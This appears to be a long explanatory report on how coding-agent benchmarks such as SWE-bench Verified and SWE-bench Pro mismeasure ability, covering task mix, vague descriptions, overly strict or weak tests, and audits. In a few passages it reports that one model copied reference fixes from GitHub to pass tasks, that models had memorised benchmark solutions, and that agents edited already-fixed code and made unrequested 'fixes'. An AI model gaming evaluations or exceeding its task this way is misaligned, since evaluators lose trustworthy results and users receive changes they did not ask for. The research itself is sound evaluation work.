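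*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), another record of real use, shows a different mix of work. It contains almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers chose to share. The most common specific request was to understand existing code, at 18.2% of messages. Work with the version-control program Git came next at 12.6%, followed by debugging and writing new code at 12.1% each. In a quarter of the sessions, the developer wrote all the code that went into the project, and the agent helped in other ways, such as explaining code. A benchmark that grades only patches would not count this help.

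Slinko and colleagues applied their own classifier to longer sessions from SWE-chat and two other public collections, and found a different mix of work in each. They argue that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that benchmark builders should name the users they have in mind, measure what those users do, and match the tasks to it.

They also ran a pilot to test the effect of giving models the same work in steps. A language model divided each of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three successive messages, with instructions to keep every requirement and add none. Four models then attempted both versions of each task three times, in the same scaffold and with the same final tests. Splitting the tasks roughly doubled the cost but had no stable effect on resolve rates, which shifted in different directions for different models, mostly by about as much as they varied between repeated runs.

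The pilot only partly imitates a real session. The researchers set the messages in advance, so a later message could not respond to a mistake the agent had just made. The tasks were also still features and bug fixes, so the result does not show how well agents plan or review code.

### Reweighting the tasks

If a benchmark has too many short tasks for some purpose, one remedy is to give the long ones more weight. Suppose an agent solves 95% of the tasks that take under 15 minutes, 85% of those that take up to an hour, 50% of those that take one to four hours, and none of the longer ones. Suppose also that these four bands make up 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of a company's work. The scores are then:

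**SWE-bench Verified: 0.388 × 95% + 0.522 × 85% + 0.084 × 50% + 0.006 × 0% = 85.4%**

**Company's work: 0.20 × 95% + 0.30 × 85% + 0.30 × 50% + 0.20 × 0% = 59.5%**

The whole 26-point difference comes from the mix of tasks.

The success rates are invented, but some real models come close to them. The testing company Vals AI reports results for each time band on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, last updated in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 88%, 76%, 50% and 0% of the tasks in the four bands. Its overall score was 78.2%, which would fall to about 55% with the company's mix of tasks.

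Reweighting can also separate models with nearly equal scores. In the same scaffold, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 80.0% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.6%, but Sonnet 5 solved 76% of the tasks in the one-to-four-hour band, compared with 52% for Gemini. With the company's mix of tasks, Sonnet 5 would lead by about 76% to 64%. The mix matters less for the best models because they solve nearly everything. Claude Opus 5 would drop only from 97.0% to about 96%.

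All these reweighted scores depend heavily on the three tasks that represent work of more than four hours. Each is worth 0.2 points in the ordinary score but 6.7 points in the company's mix. Opus 5 solved all three, but an agent that solves only half of such tasks on average would also solve all three one time in eight. A standard formula for effective sample size (1 divided by the sum of the squared task weights) gives about 62 for the reweighted benchmark, so the new score is roughly as precise as one from 62 equally weighted tasks, even though it uses all 500. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar check in its method for reweighting benchmarks, which rejects any weighting that depends on too few tasks.

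### Work that no weighting can recover

Reweighting needs at least some tasks of each type. For example, code review cannot count for 10% of a SWE-bench Verified score, because the benchmark has no code review tasks from which to calculate a success rate. Xu and colleagues therefore limit their method to the types of task that a benchmark already contains.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, analyse mathematically how a wrong mix differs from a gap when tasks are arranged by difficulty. If a benchmark only has the wrong proportions of easy and hard tasks, the error in comparing two models has an upper limit, which shrinks as the proportions approach those of the target work. This limit assumes that the difference between the models changes gradually with difficulty. If the benchmark has no tasks in some range of difficulty, a model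 can improve within that range without changing its score, and repeating the test won't reveal the improvement. In a 50-task version of SWE-bench, the widest gap covered about 15% of the difficulty range. The same problem arises when a whole type of work is missing.

A benchmark can also lack some kinds of work within a time band. The long tasks in SWE-bench Verified are the few that passed OpenAI's screening for clear descriptions and fair tests. Giving them more weight treats two-hour fixes to projects such as Django as representative of all of a company's two-hour tasks. If the company's tasks are vaguer or affect more of its code, the agent may solve far fewer than 50% of them, and even the reweighted 59.5% would be too high.

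Some newer benchmarks fill this gap by adding tasks of the missing types. About two-thirds of the tasks in *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) involve refactoring, often together with a bug fix or a new feature. In the coding part of *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), only 10 of the 80 tasks are bug fixes. The others include testing, data analysis and algorithm engineering. The requests are written as if from product managers, testers and operations staff as well as developers, but the agent's changes still have to pass hidden tests.

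Slinko and colleagues took some of their SWE-bench Pro tasks and added questions about how the project's code works. They kept a question only if a script could produce evidence for the answer by running in the repository. This requirement excludes questions such as why the developers chose a particular architecture. A language model then compared each agent's answer with a hidden reference answer, and judged between 70% and 83% of the answers correct, depending on the model that gave them. The researchers say it is still unclear how to check an agent's planning or code review automatically.

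## How much does a clear task description help the agent?

A test can reject good work if the test depends on a detail that the task description leaves out, such as the name of a new function. A human developer who noticed the omission could ask about it. Most benchmarks don't allow questions, so their builders either discard vague tasks or add the missing details to the description.

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI discarded tasks whose issue descriptions were too vague. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told reviewers to imagine an experienced engineer who has the code and the text of the issue but can't ask for clarification. An issue could leave some gaps as long as it had a sensible interpretation. An engineer should be able to solve the remaining tasks without asking questions, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent asks for clarification when it needs to.

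### From a short request to a full specification

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) supplements a problem statement written like an ordinary issue with a list of requirements based on what the tests check and, where needed, an interface section naming the functions and classes that the tests expect.

One of the tasks comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every published book. According to the problem statement, Open Library gets book details from Amazon and another database, and needs Google Books as a fallback. The requirements add eight specific points. For example, a function called `stage_from_google_books` must fetch and save the details, and the program may use Google Books only when a request has two particular options switched on.

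An agent could hardly guess the function's name, which matters mainly because other code, including the tests, may call the function. The rule about the two options is a decision about how the product should behave, so an agent that gets it wrong has built the wrong thing, even if no test checks it.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a benchmark that uses shorter requests, reports that the full description has 6,008 characters and about 39 names from the code. Snorkel AI contrasts it with one of its own requests, which has 639 characters and no names from the code.

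Real users often give even less information. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13,530 sessions in which developers used a commercial coding assistant to change code. In about 53% of sessions, the developer began by describing the problem clearly ("Exported dates are one day early" rather than "The export looks off") but gave no opinion about its cause. Only 19% opened with both a clear description and a correct idea of the cause.

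### The same tests with less information

To measure how much their added requirements and interface section helped, Deng and colleagues removed both and kept the same tests. GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 3.2 percentage points to 0.2.

Deng and colleagues blame the tests, which reject valid solutions when the agent has more freedom to choose names and structure. That probably explains a good part of the drop, but the shorter descriptions also left out product decisions such as the rule about the two options. The experiment removed names and decisions together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Running the tasks with the interface section but without the requirements would help to separate them. (Even the full descriptions have gaps, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*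 reports that some still omit requirements the tests enforce.)

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also let agents ask questions. GPT-4o reduced each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues to a vague summary. Six models then worked from the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary with the chance to question a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user and could see the full issue. The tests were the same in all three conditions.

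All six models did better with questions than with the summary alone, by up to 74% in relative terms, and did best with the full issue. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score, while the older Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%.

The study's design probably exaggerates how much a vague description hurts the agent. GPT-4o was told to make the summaries too abstract to solve the task from, and they contain fewer code snippets and error messages than naturally vague issues do. The full-issue version also included developers' later discussion, which SWE-bench normally hides. On the other hand, the simulated user was unusually helpful, because it had information about which files needed editing.

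These results also depended on telling the models that details were missing and that they must ask for them. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues mixed full issues with vague summaries and let the models decide whether to ask. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the summaries and Claude Haiku 3.5 on 97%. Stronger encouragement cut Sonnet 4's figure to 18%, and it asked needless questions on only 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instructions, while Llama 3.1 70B, when strongly encouraged, asked about nearly everything. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may judge better when to ask.

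### When the right change is no change

A clear description can still be out of date. For example, developers sometimes receive reports of bugs that somebody has already fixed. Benchmarks like SWE-bench exclude this situation because every task needs a test that fails before the fix.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to issues that have already been fixed. The researchers applied the human-written fix to 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and then gave agents the original issues. The right response was to leave the program's code unchanged, although agents could still add tests, comments or documentation. The five models changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the project's history showed the fix as its latest entry.

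Among the runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 made needless changes, about 47% included at least one edit that had no effect on what the program did. But in 87% of the runs with needless changes, the agent also "fixed" something other than the reported bug.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code unchanged.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
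|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Under each of the last two instructions, Sonnet 4.6 recognized in around 80% of runs that the bug was gone, but it was much more likely to leave the code alone when the instructions presented this as an acceptable result.

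The choice of instruction made little difference to resolve rates on the ordinary versions of the tasks, where the bug is still present. An agent that edits code without checking whether the bug is there can therefore score as well on SWE-bench Verified as one that checks first.

The last instruction, which permits agents to do nothing, also makes them more likely to leave broken code unchanged. Gloaguen and colleagues gave the same two models 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already attempted a fix and failed. Without the instruction, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 71% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. With it, these figures rose to 81% and 94%. So the instruction made agents more willing to stop, but not better at telling whether a bug had been fixed.

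### Benchmarks with simulated users

In most real sessions the user can answer questions and correct mistakes. Several 2026 benchmarks imitate this by having a language model play the user.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) adapts 75 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and two other benchmarks. A simulated user, who behaves like a terse senior developer, opens with a brief request, inspects the agent's changes and gradually reveals further requirements. The final grading is the same as in the original benchmarks.

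| Model | Full description | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The two strongest models lost about half of their successes. Sonnet 4.6's drop is small enough to be due to chance, since each task is worth 1.3 points and the researchers ran the full-description version only once.

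Splitting the work across several messages probably isn't the main problem. When the JetBrains researchers split SWE-bench Pro tasks into three messages, resolve rates didn't change consistently, but their messages always contained every requirement. In SWE-Interact, the simulated user sometimes left one out. Raghavendra and colleagues used a language model to label the causes of 287 failed runs. Forgotten requirements and technical mistakes each accounted for about a third of the labels. Another 12% were for requirements the user never mentioned, and those failures aren't evidence of the agent's ability.

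The simulated user's terseness doesn't explain most of the drop either. With a plainer simulated user, which gave the requirements more readily, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both resolved 29.3% of the tasks. That is only four to seven points above their scores with the terse user in the same comparison, and still about 20 points below their scores with the full description. Even a cooperative simulated user may paraphrase the specification and lose exact details needed to pass the tests, which could explain the remaining gap.

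UserSWE, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, runs its tests after every turn, so it can show how agents improve over a conversation. It has 72 tasks, and these are the shares that four of its 11 agents had solved after one, three and eight turns:

| Agent | 1 turn | 3 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 81.9% |
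| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 36.1% | 56.9% |

GPT-6 Astra goes from last of these four to first, though it finishes only four tasks ahead of Fable 5.1. Better information explains only part of the steep rise in scores. In 22 of the tasks, the user has a second issue to raise after the first, which lowers the one-turn scores. The simulated user also bases its feedback partly on the test results, so each extra turn gives the agent another attempt and a hint about what went wrong.

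Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the user's clarity separately, on the 50 tasks with a single issue. They compared a user who was always clear and right about the cause with one whose clarity and accuracy varied as they do in real sessions. Their score rewards solving a task early:

**score = (K + 1 − k) / K if the agent solves the task, and 0 if it does not**

Here *K* is the number of turns allowed and *k* is the number used. A turn that doesn't change the code counts as half. With five turns allowed, an agent that succeeds on the first turn scores 1, and one that succeeds on the third scores 0.6. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.656 with the clear user and 0.580 with the varied one. Opus 5 barely changed, from 0.688 to 0.668, and Kimi K3 did slightly better with the varied user. Clear wording seems to help some agents much more than others.

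The simulated users in all these benchmarks may not behave like real ones. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested this on 89 recorded sessions. At each point where the real user had replied, a simulator wrote its own reply, and a language model rated how similar the two were from 0 to 100. SWE-Interact's simulator averaged 35. The simulator from *SWE-Together* (2026), a Meta benchmark built from recorded sessions, averaged 51, and *SWE-WhatIf*'s own simulator averaged 53.

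The comparison is a little unfair to SWE-Interact, whose simulator plays a general type of developer rather than a particular person. But in 70% of its replayed sessions, the simulator also asked for work that the real user had never requested. The choice of simulator can change the results, too. Opus 4.8 resolved 22.7% of SWE-Interact's tasks when Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did.

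### Adapting the tests to the solution

Another approach keeps the short request and makes the tests more flexible. Senior SWE-Bench has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. For new features, it combines tests written in advance with a "validation agent," a language model that follows experts' instructions and writes further tests to suit each submitted solution. If a coding agent gives a function an unexpected name, the new tests can call it by that name and still check what it does.

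Claude Opus 5.5 leads the benchmark with 61.8% on its basic measure, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 60%. On a stricter measure, which also requires good code that follows the project's conventions, they score 39.3% and 36.8%. We can't tell how much the short requests lower these scores, because Snorkel AI hasn't published scores for the same tasks with full descriptions.

Flexible tests also make the grading depend on a language model's judgment. Snorkel AI says it discarded fewer than 5% of the validation agent's trials after checking them against solutions known to be good or bad. Snorkel developed the benchmark with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, but it sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that existing benchmarks fall short. An independent check of the validation agent would therefore be valuable.

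### How much of the score comes from the description

The experiments that kept the tests fixed give a rough idea of how much agents' scores depend on the task description. The last column shows each model's score without a description as a share of its score with the full description.

| Experiment | How the agent could get missing details | Score kept |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, problem statement only | From the code | 32–36% |
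| SWE-Interact | From a simulated user, over many messages | 51–88% |
| Ambig-SWE | By asking a simulated user, as instructed | 54–89% |

About a tenth to two-thirds of a score can therefore depend on whether someone has written down what the agent needs to know. The two-thirds figure probably overstates the agents' own weakness, because it includes correct solutions that the tests rejected. The one-tenth figure is probably too low for everyday use, because the model was told to ask questions and the user had the full issue at hand.

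The range is wide partly because the experiments used different models and tasks, and partly because the loss depends on how a team works. If a team writes detailed tickets, the ordinary benchmark score may need little correction for task clarity. A team that sends one-line requests should expect a lower success rate than the benchmark reports, especially if nobody is available to answer questions or the requirements are scattered among several colleagues.

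## Do the tests judge solutions correctly?

If a task description omits a detail that the tests require, the tests are partly at fault. An overly strict test rejects a correct solution for differing from the human one in a way the task description does not rule out. A low-coverage test checks too little, so it accepts a wrong or incomplete solution.

Both faults come from using tests for a purpose their developers didn't intend. The developer who wrote the tests for a pull request wanted to confirm that one particular change worked. They knew the names of the new functions and could use them in the tests, and they had little reason to check for mistakes that the change didn't contain. A benchmark like SWE-bench runs the same tests on thousands of changes by agents that may have solved the problem differently or made different mistakes.

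OpenAI describes an overly strict test in a task called pylint-4551. Pyreverse, a tool that comes with Pylint, draws diagrams of a program's classes. It ignored type hints, which are labels in Python code for the kind of value a variable holds, and a user filed an issue asking for the types to appear in the diagrams. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. The tests import it by name, so a solution without a function with that name fails before the tests check any diagram. SWE-bench's rule on import errors should have removed this task, but neither that rule nor the reviewers who screened SWE-bench Verified did so.

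The tests in sympy-18199 check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. The description reports only one bug, in `nthroot_mod`, a function that looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. When that remainder is zero, zero is an answer, but the function failed to return it. The pull request fixed this bug and two others that users had reported separately, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

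Tests can also accept incorrect solutions, as *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows with a task from the charting library Seaborn. The task asks for a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data, but the test covers only the case where both the x and the y values have gaps. An IBM agent's solution removed the gaps from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the test, although a user with a gap in only one list would get an error message instead of a curve.

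### How the two faults affect a score

The combined effect depends on how good the agent is. Let *c* be the share of an agent's solutions that are really correct, *r* the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and *a* the share of incorrect solutions that they accept. Then:

**score = c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × a**

Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct solutions and accept 20% of incorrect ones. An agent that is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. This is close to the true rate, even though the tests misjudge 13 of every 100 solutions. An agent that is right 20% of the time scores 34%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 86.5%.

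So the same tests can overstate a weak agent's ability and understate a strong agent's. They also shrink the measured difference between the two agents from 75 points to 52.5. In practice, *r* and *a* vary between agents, which can also change the ranking. As agents improve, they produce fewer wrong solutions for low-coverage tests to accept, so overly strict tests matter more.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

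By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they reported.

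OpenAI reported in February 2026 that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible. In 49 of them, the tests required a particular implementation, as in pylint-4551. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention, as in sympy-18199. The other seven had various problems.

*PAIChecker* (2026) compared each pull request with its issue for all 500 tasks in the benchmark and found a mismatch in 68 (13.6%). One type of mismatch is a pull request that does more than was requested in the issue.

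The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. If they were truly unsolvable, a perfect agent would score 83.6%:

**(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%**

The best score at the time, 80.9%, was just below this ceiling, but later models scored well above it. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so it failed only 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Most of the faulty tasks were therefore possible to pass in practice, at least for a model that could guess or already knew what the tests required.

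The ceiling could also be too high, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently. Those tasks are less likely to have overly strict tests, but they could easily have low-coverage tests, since a task is easier to pass when its tests accept wrong solutions. Auditing only the tasks that o3 did not solve consistently was therefore a poor way to find low-coverage tests.

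### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automated filter checked the descriptions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken.

Those 286 tasks went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and no longer recommends using it.

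Models had meanwhile improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on the same tasks in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks solved and 144 failed. Even if every failure was on a broken task, the model must have passed many other broken ones:

**Agent-assisted review: 200 − 144 = 56**

**Engineers' review: 249 − 144 = 105**

These are minimums, and each failure on a sound task would raise them by one.

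Low-coverage tests partly explain this, since they make a task easier to pass. The agent-assisted review identified low coverage as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), and it was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% (about 69). But even if the model passed all of these tasks, it must also have passed at least 26 broken tasks with a different main fault by the review's classification, or at least 36 by the engineers'.

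Some of these passes were probably good guesses. A strict test rejects a solution only if it differs from the human one in a detail the test checks, and an agent that follows the project's conventions may choose the expected name or value without being told. Guessing correctly in this way is partly skill, because a new developer on the project would have to do the same.

Prior knowledge is another explanation. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One requires a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting with this name around version 4.1. With further probing, OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested had been trained on some of the benchmark's tasks or solutions.

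An agent with internet access can also look up the human-written fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied these fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

### Looking for wrong solutions that passed

OpenAI's audits examined tasks. Other researchers have examined the solutions themselves, by checking whether those that passed SWE-bench Verified were really correct.

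For UTBoost, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests. Whenever an agent's solution and the reference solution gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the case manually. The program that reads test results from log files had also caused errors in the lists of required tests for 54% of the tasks, and the team corrected that program.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) noted that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so an agent could break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. They ran all the project's tests, then had a language model write more tests to expose differences between each agent's solution and the reference solution. Finally, they inspected a sample of the solutions that differed.

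*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more adversarial method. A language model first writes tests for relevant code that the original tests never run. It then writes plausible but wrong solutions that pass the existing tests, and adds new tests to catch them.

All these methods compare solutions with the reference solution, which may contain choices that the task left open. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the task description. One AI agent examines each passing solution and writes tests for any stated requirement that the solution seems to violate. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and a second agent agrees that the description requires the tested behavior.

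| Study | Agents | Passing solutions judged wrong | Effect on resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, *UTBoost* | 45 on the 2024 leaderboard | 169 solutions | Top score falls from 55.0% to 53.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, all project tests | 3 | 7.8% | Average fall of 4.5 points |
| Wang and colleagues, with inspection | 3 | About 11% | Average fall of just over 6 points |
| Yu and colleagues, *SWE-ABS* | Top 30 at the end of 2025 | 19.8% | Average fall of 14.6 points |
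| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6% | Score falls from 80.5% to 74.4% |

The 7.8% figure, which comes from running all the project's tests, is the hardest to dispute. The project's developers wrote those tests, the reference solution passes them, and the researchers excluded tests that were unreliable or only checked coding style. The other figures depend more on judgment about what counts as correct.

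It is often hard to judge whether a solution is correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 solutions that behaved differently from the reference solution. They found 22 definitely wrong and 4 definitely right, but couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify what should happen. One of the wrong solutions stopped SymPy from reporting a false error by switching off the check in one mode, which also stopped it from reporting real errors in that mode. The 11% estimate counts only clear cases like this one, so the true figure may be higher.

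The SWE-ABS figure may be too high. The researchers checked their new tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict, because they required details of the reference solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. When they instead left out the new tests for those 53 tasks, the average fall was 11.2 points.

Even the paper's main example is debatable. In this Django task, agents must implement a new way to pass a database password to another program. The reference solution first converts the password to text. 25 agents' solutions don't, and they fail a new test that uses a number as the password. The conversion is sensible, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. A reviewer could reasonably call the solutions incomplete or the new test too strict.

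Stronger tests also change the rankings. The UTBoost corrections changed the rank of 11 of 45 agents and left the top two tied. With the SWE-ABS tests, all 30 agents changed position. The top agent, TRAE, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and fell to fifth place, while the runner-up lost only 12 points and moved into first. The original ranking partly reflected how often agents' incorrect solutions passed weak tests.

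Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. The SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. Yao and colleagues rejected 29.2% of passing solutions on SWE-bench Pro, which reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 51.4% to 36.4%. One reason may be that SWE-bench Pro's longer task descriptions contain more requirements for the tests to miss.

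Writing new tests for a benchmark doesn't guarantee good coverage either. DeepSWE's builders wrote its tasks and tests from scratch, but Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing solutions they examined. This figure depends on the judgment of two AI agents, although each rejection comes with a test that anyone can run.

### Looking for correct solutions that failed

Overly strict tests are harder to identify from results than weak ones. If a wrong solution passes, one new test can prove that the old ones were too weak, but if a solution fails, somebody has to decide whether it was wrong or solved the task correctly in a way the tests didn't allow.

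*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to identify tasks with overly strict tests. The models read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. A task counted as overly strict only if both models judged that some would fail. Among tasks already classified using earlier evidence, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

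It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. In one flagged task, a Django form crashes when a user enters an extremely large year. According to the issue, a solution only has to stop the crash, but the test requires the form to return exactly the text `0-0-0`. A solution that returns what the user typed, as the form already does with other invalid dates, would fail.

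The top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Overly strict tests are therefore much harder to pass, but agents still often pass them.

Aggarwal and Hu asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen these tests, then regraded 2,186 failed solutions to find out how many correct ones the tests had rejected. With the looser tests, 61% of the regraded solutions passed. If all the solutions that passed were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or nine percentage points, and all but two agents would change rank.

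But looser tests accept more wrong solutions. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the solutions that had failed now passed, and several of those they inspected had real faults. The nine-point gain is therefore an upper limit.

This gain and the 14.6-point loss in the SWE-ABS study apply to similar groups of leading agents. They partly cancel out, so an agent's overall score may be closer to the truth than either figure alone suggests. Simply subtracting one from the other would be a mistake, though, because both are uncertain and nobody has applied both corrections to the same solutions.

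### Why METR found so few rejected solutions

METR's results seem to contradict OpenAI's. In a study of whether project maintainers would accept agents' code, METR also showed the maintainers 31 solutions that had failed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. These covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of them (3.7%). OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited.

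Most of the difference probably comes from how each group chose its sample. OpenAI examined only tasks that a strong model kept failing, and overly strict tests are one of the main reasons for such failures. METR's study covered agents from 2024 and 2025, some of them much weaker than o3. Weak agents also fail many tasks with fair tests because their code is wrong.

Aggarwal and Hu's results show that the choice of tasks matters a lot. Their method flagged 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the top agents solved, and 85% of the tasks that none of them solved. METR used only three projects, but that probably matters less, because the share of flagged tasks was between 20% and 31% in every project with at least 20 tasks.

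The two groups also measured different things. OpenAI's reviewers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would have accepted a particular solution that the tests rejected. If an agent writes bad code for a task with an unfair test, OpenAI counts the task as faulty, but METR does not count the solution as wrongly rejected. The maintainers could also reject working code for poor quality, which lowers METR's figure further.

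Finally, METR's sample is small. With one case in 27, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 19%.

The two findings are therefore compatible, but they apply to different situations. METR's figure suggests that most failures by the agents of that period were real. An agent that already scores above 90% fails only a few tasks, and those are much more like the ones OpenAI audited, so its failures are weaker evidence that it can't do the work.

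### Repairing the benchmark

If faulty tasks cause many of the remaining failures, repairing them should raise scores. Dan and colleagues at Reflection AI and Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, went through all 731 of the benchmark's public tasks, repairing 391 and discarding 89, which left 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the suspected faults. When one of them corrected a task's description, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new description.

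The 480 repaired or discarded tasks are 66% of the benchmark. That is about twice OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks, but the two figures aren't comparable, because 228 of the repairs mainly concerned the grading setup, such as which tests to run and how to read their results. In 141 tasks, the main problem was that the tests required something the description didn't state.

Small additions to a task's description could greatly change how many agents solved it. One task asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When the program can't read an application's name, it has to use the name of the application's folder. Agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No agent in the team's earlier tests had solved the task, but all five did once the description said to remove the `.app` ending.

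On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and failed four. Each task was solved by at least one system, so none is impossible. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the tasks, rather than the models, caused many of the earlier failures. Part of the increase in scores also comes from discarding tasks, and clearer descriptions leave less for the agent to work out.

The repair did much less about low-coverage tests. The engineers discarded 33 tasks whose tests checked too little and added one check to another task, but they didn't write new tests. In one discarded task, an agent had to write functions for storing and retrieving data, but functions that did neither could pass. OpenAI's engineers had named low coverage as the main fault in about 69 tasks, and Yao and colleagues had rejected 29.2% of passing solutions on the original benchmark. The score of 99.4% is therefore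 good evidence that the remaining tests rarely reject correct work, but weaker evidence that the work they accept is correct.

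## What happens when tasks are chosen for being hard?

Claude Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks in the repaired SWE-bench Pro, so a better agent could gain at most 0.6 percentage points. Benchmark designers often respond to such high scores by dropping easy tasks, or by writing new tasks and keeping those that current models fail. This leaves more room for scores to rise, but it can put some models at a disadvantage and increase the share of faulty tasks.

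### Which tasks separate agents

A benchmark can only separate agents through tasks that some of them solve and others don't. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted these tasks for the ten best systems on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. Of the 500 tasks, 285 had been solved by all ten systems and 51 by none, which left 164 that could separate them. The top two systems had each solved 396 tasks, 378 of them the same ones.

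Dropping uninformative tasks makes the gaps between agents look bigger without adding evidence. A lead of four tasks is 0.8 points on all 500 tasks but 2.4 points on the 164 that remain. When Liu and colleagues rescored the leaderboard on tasks that some but not all of the top 20 had solved, the scores spread out and three neighboring pairs swapped places. Still, no two neighbors in the top 30 differed by a statistically significant amount. The main benefit of dropping these tasks is that it saves money for new tasks or repeated runs.

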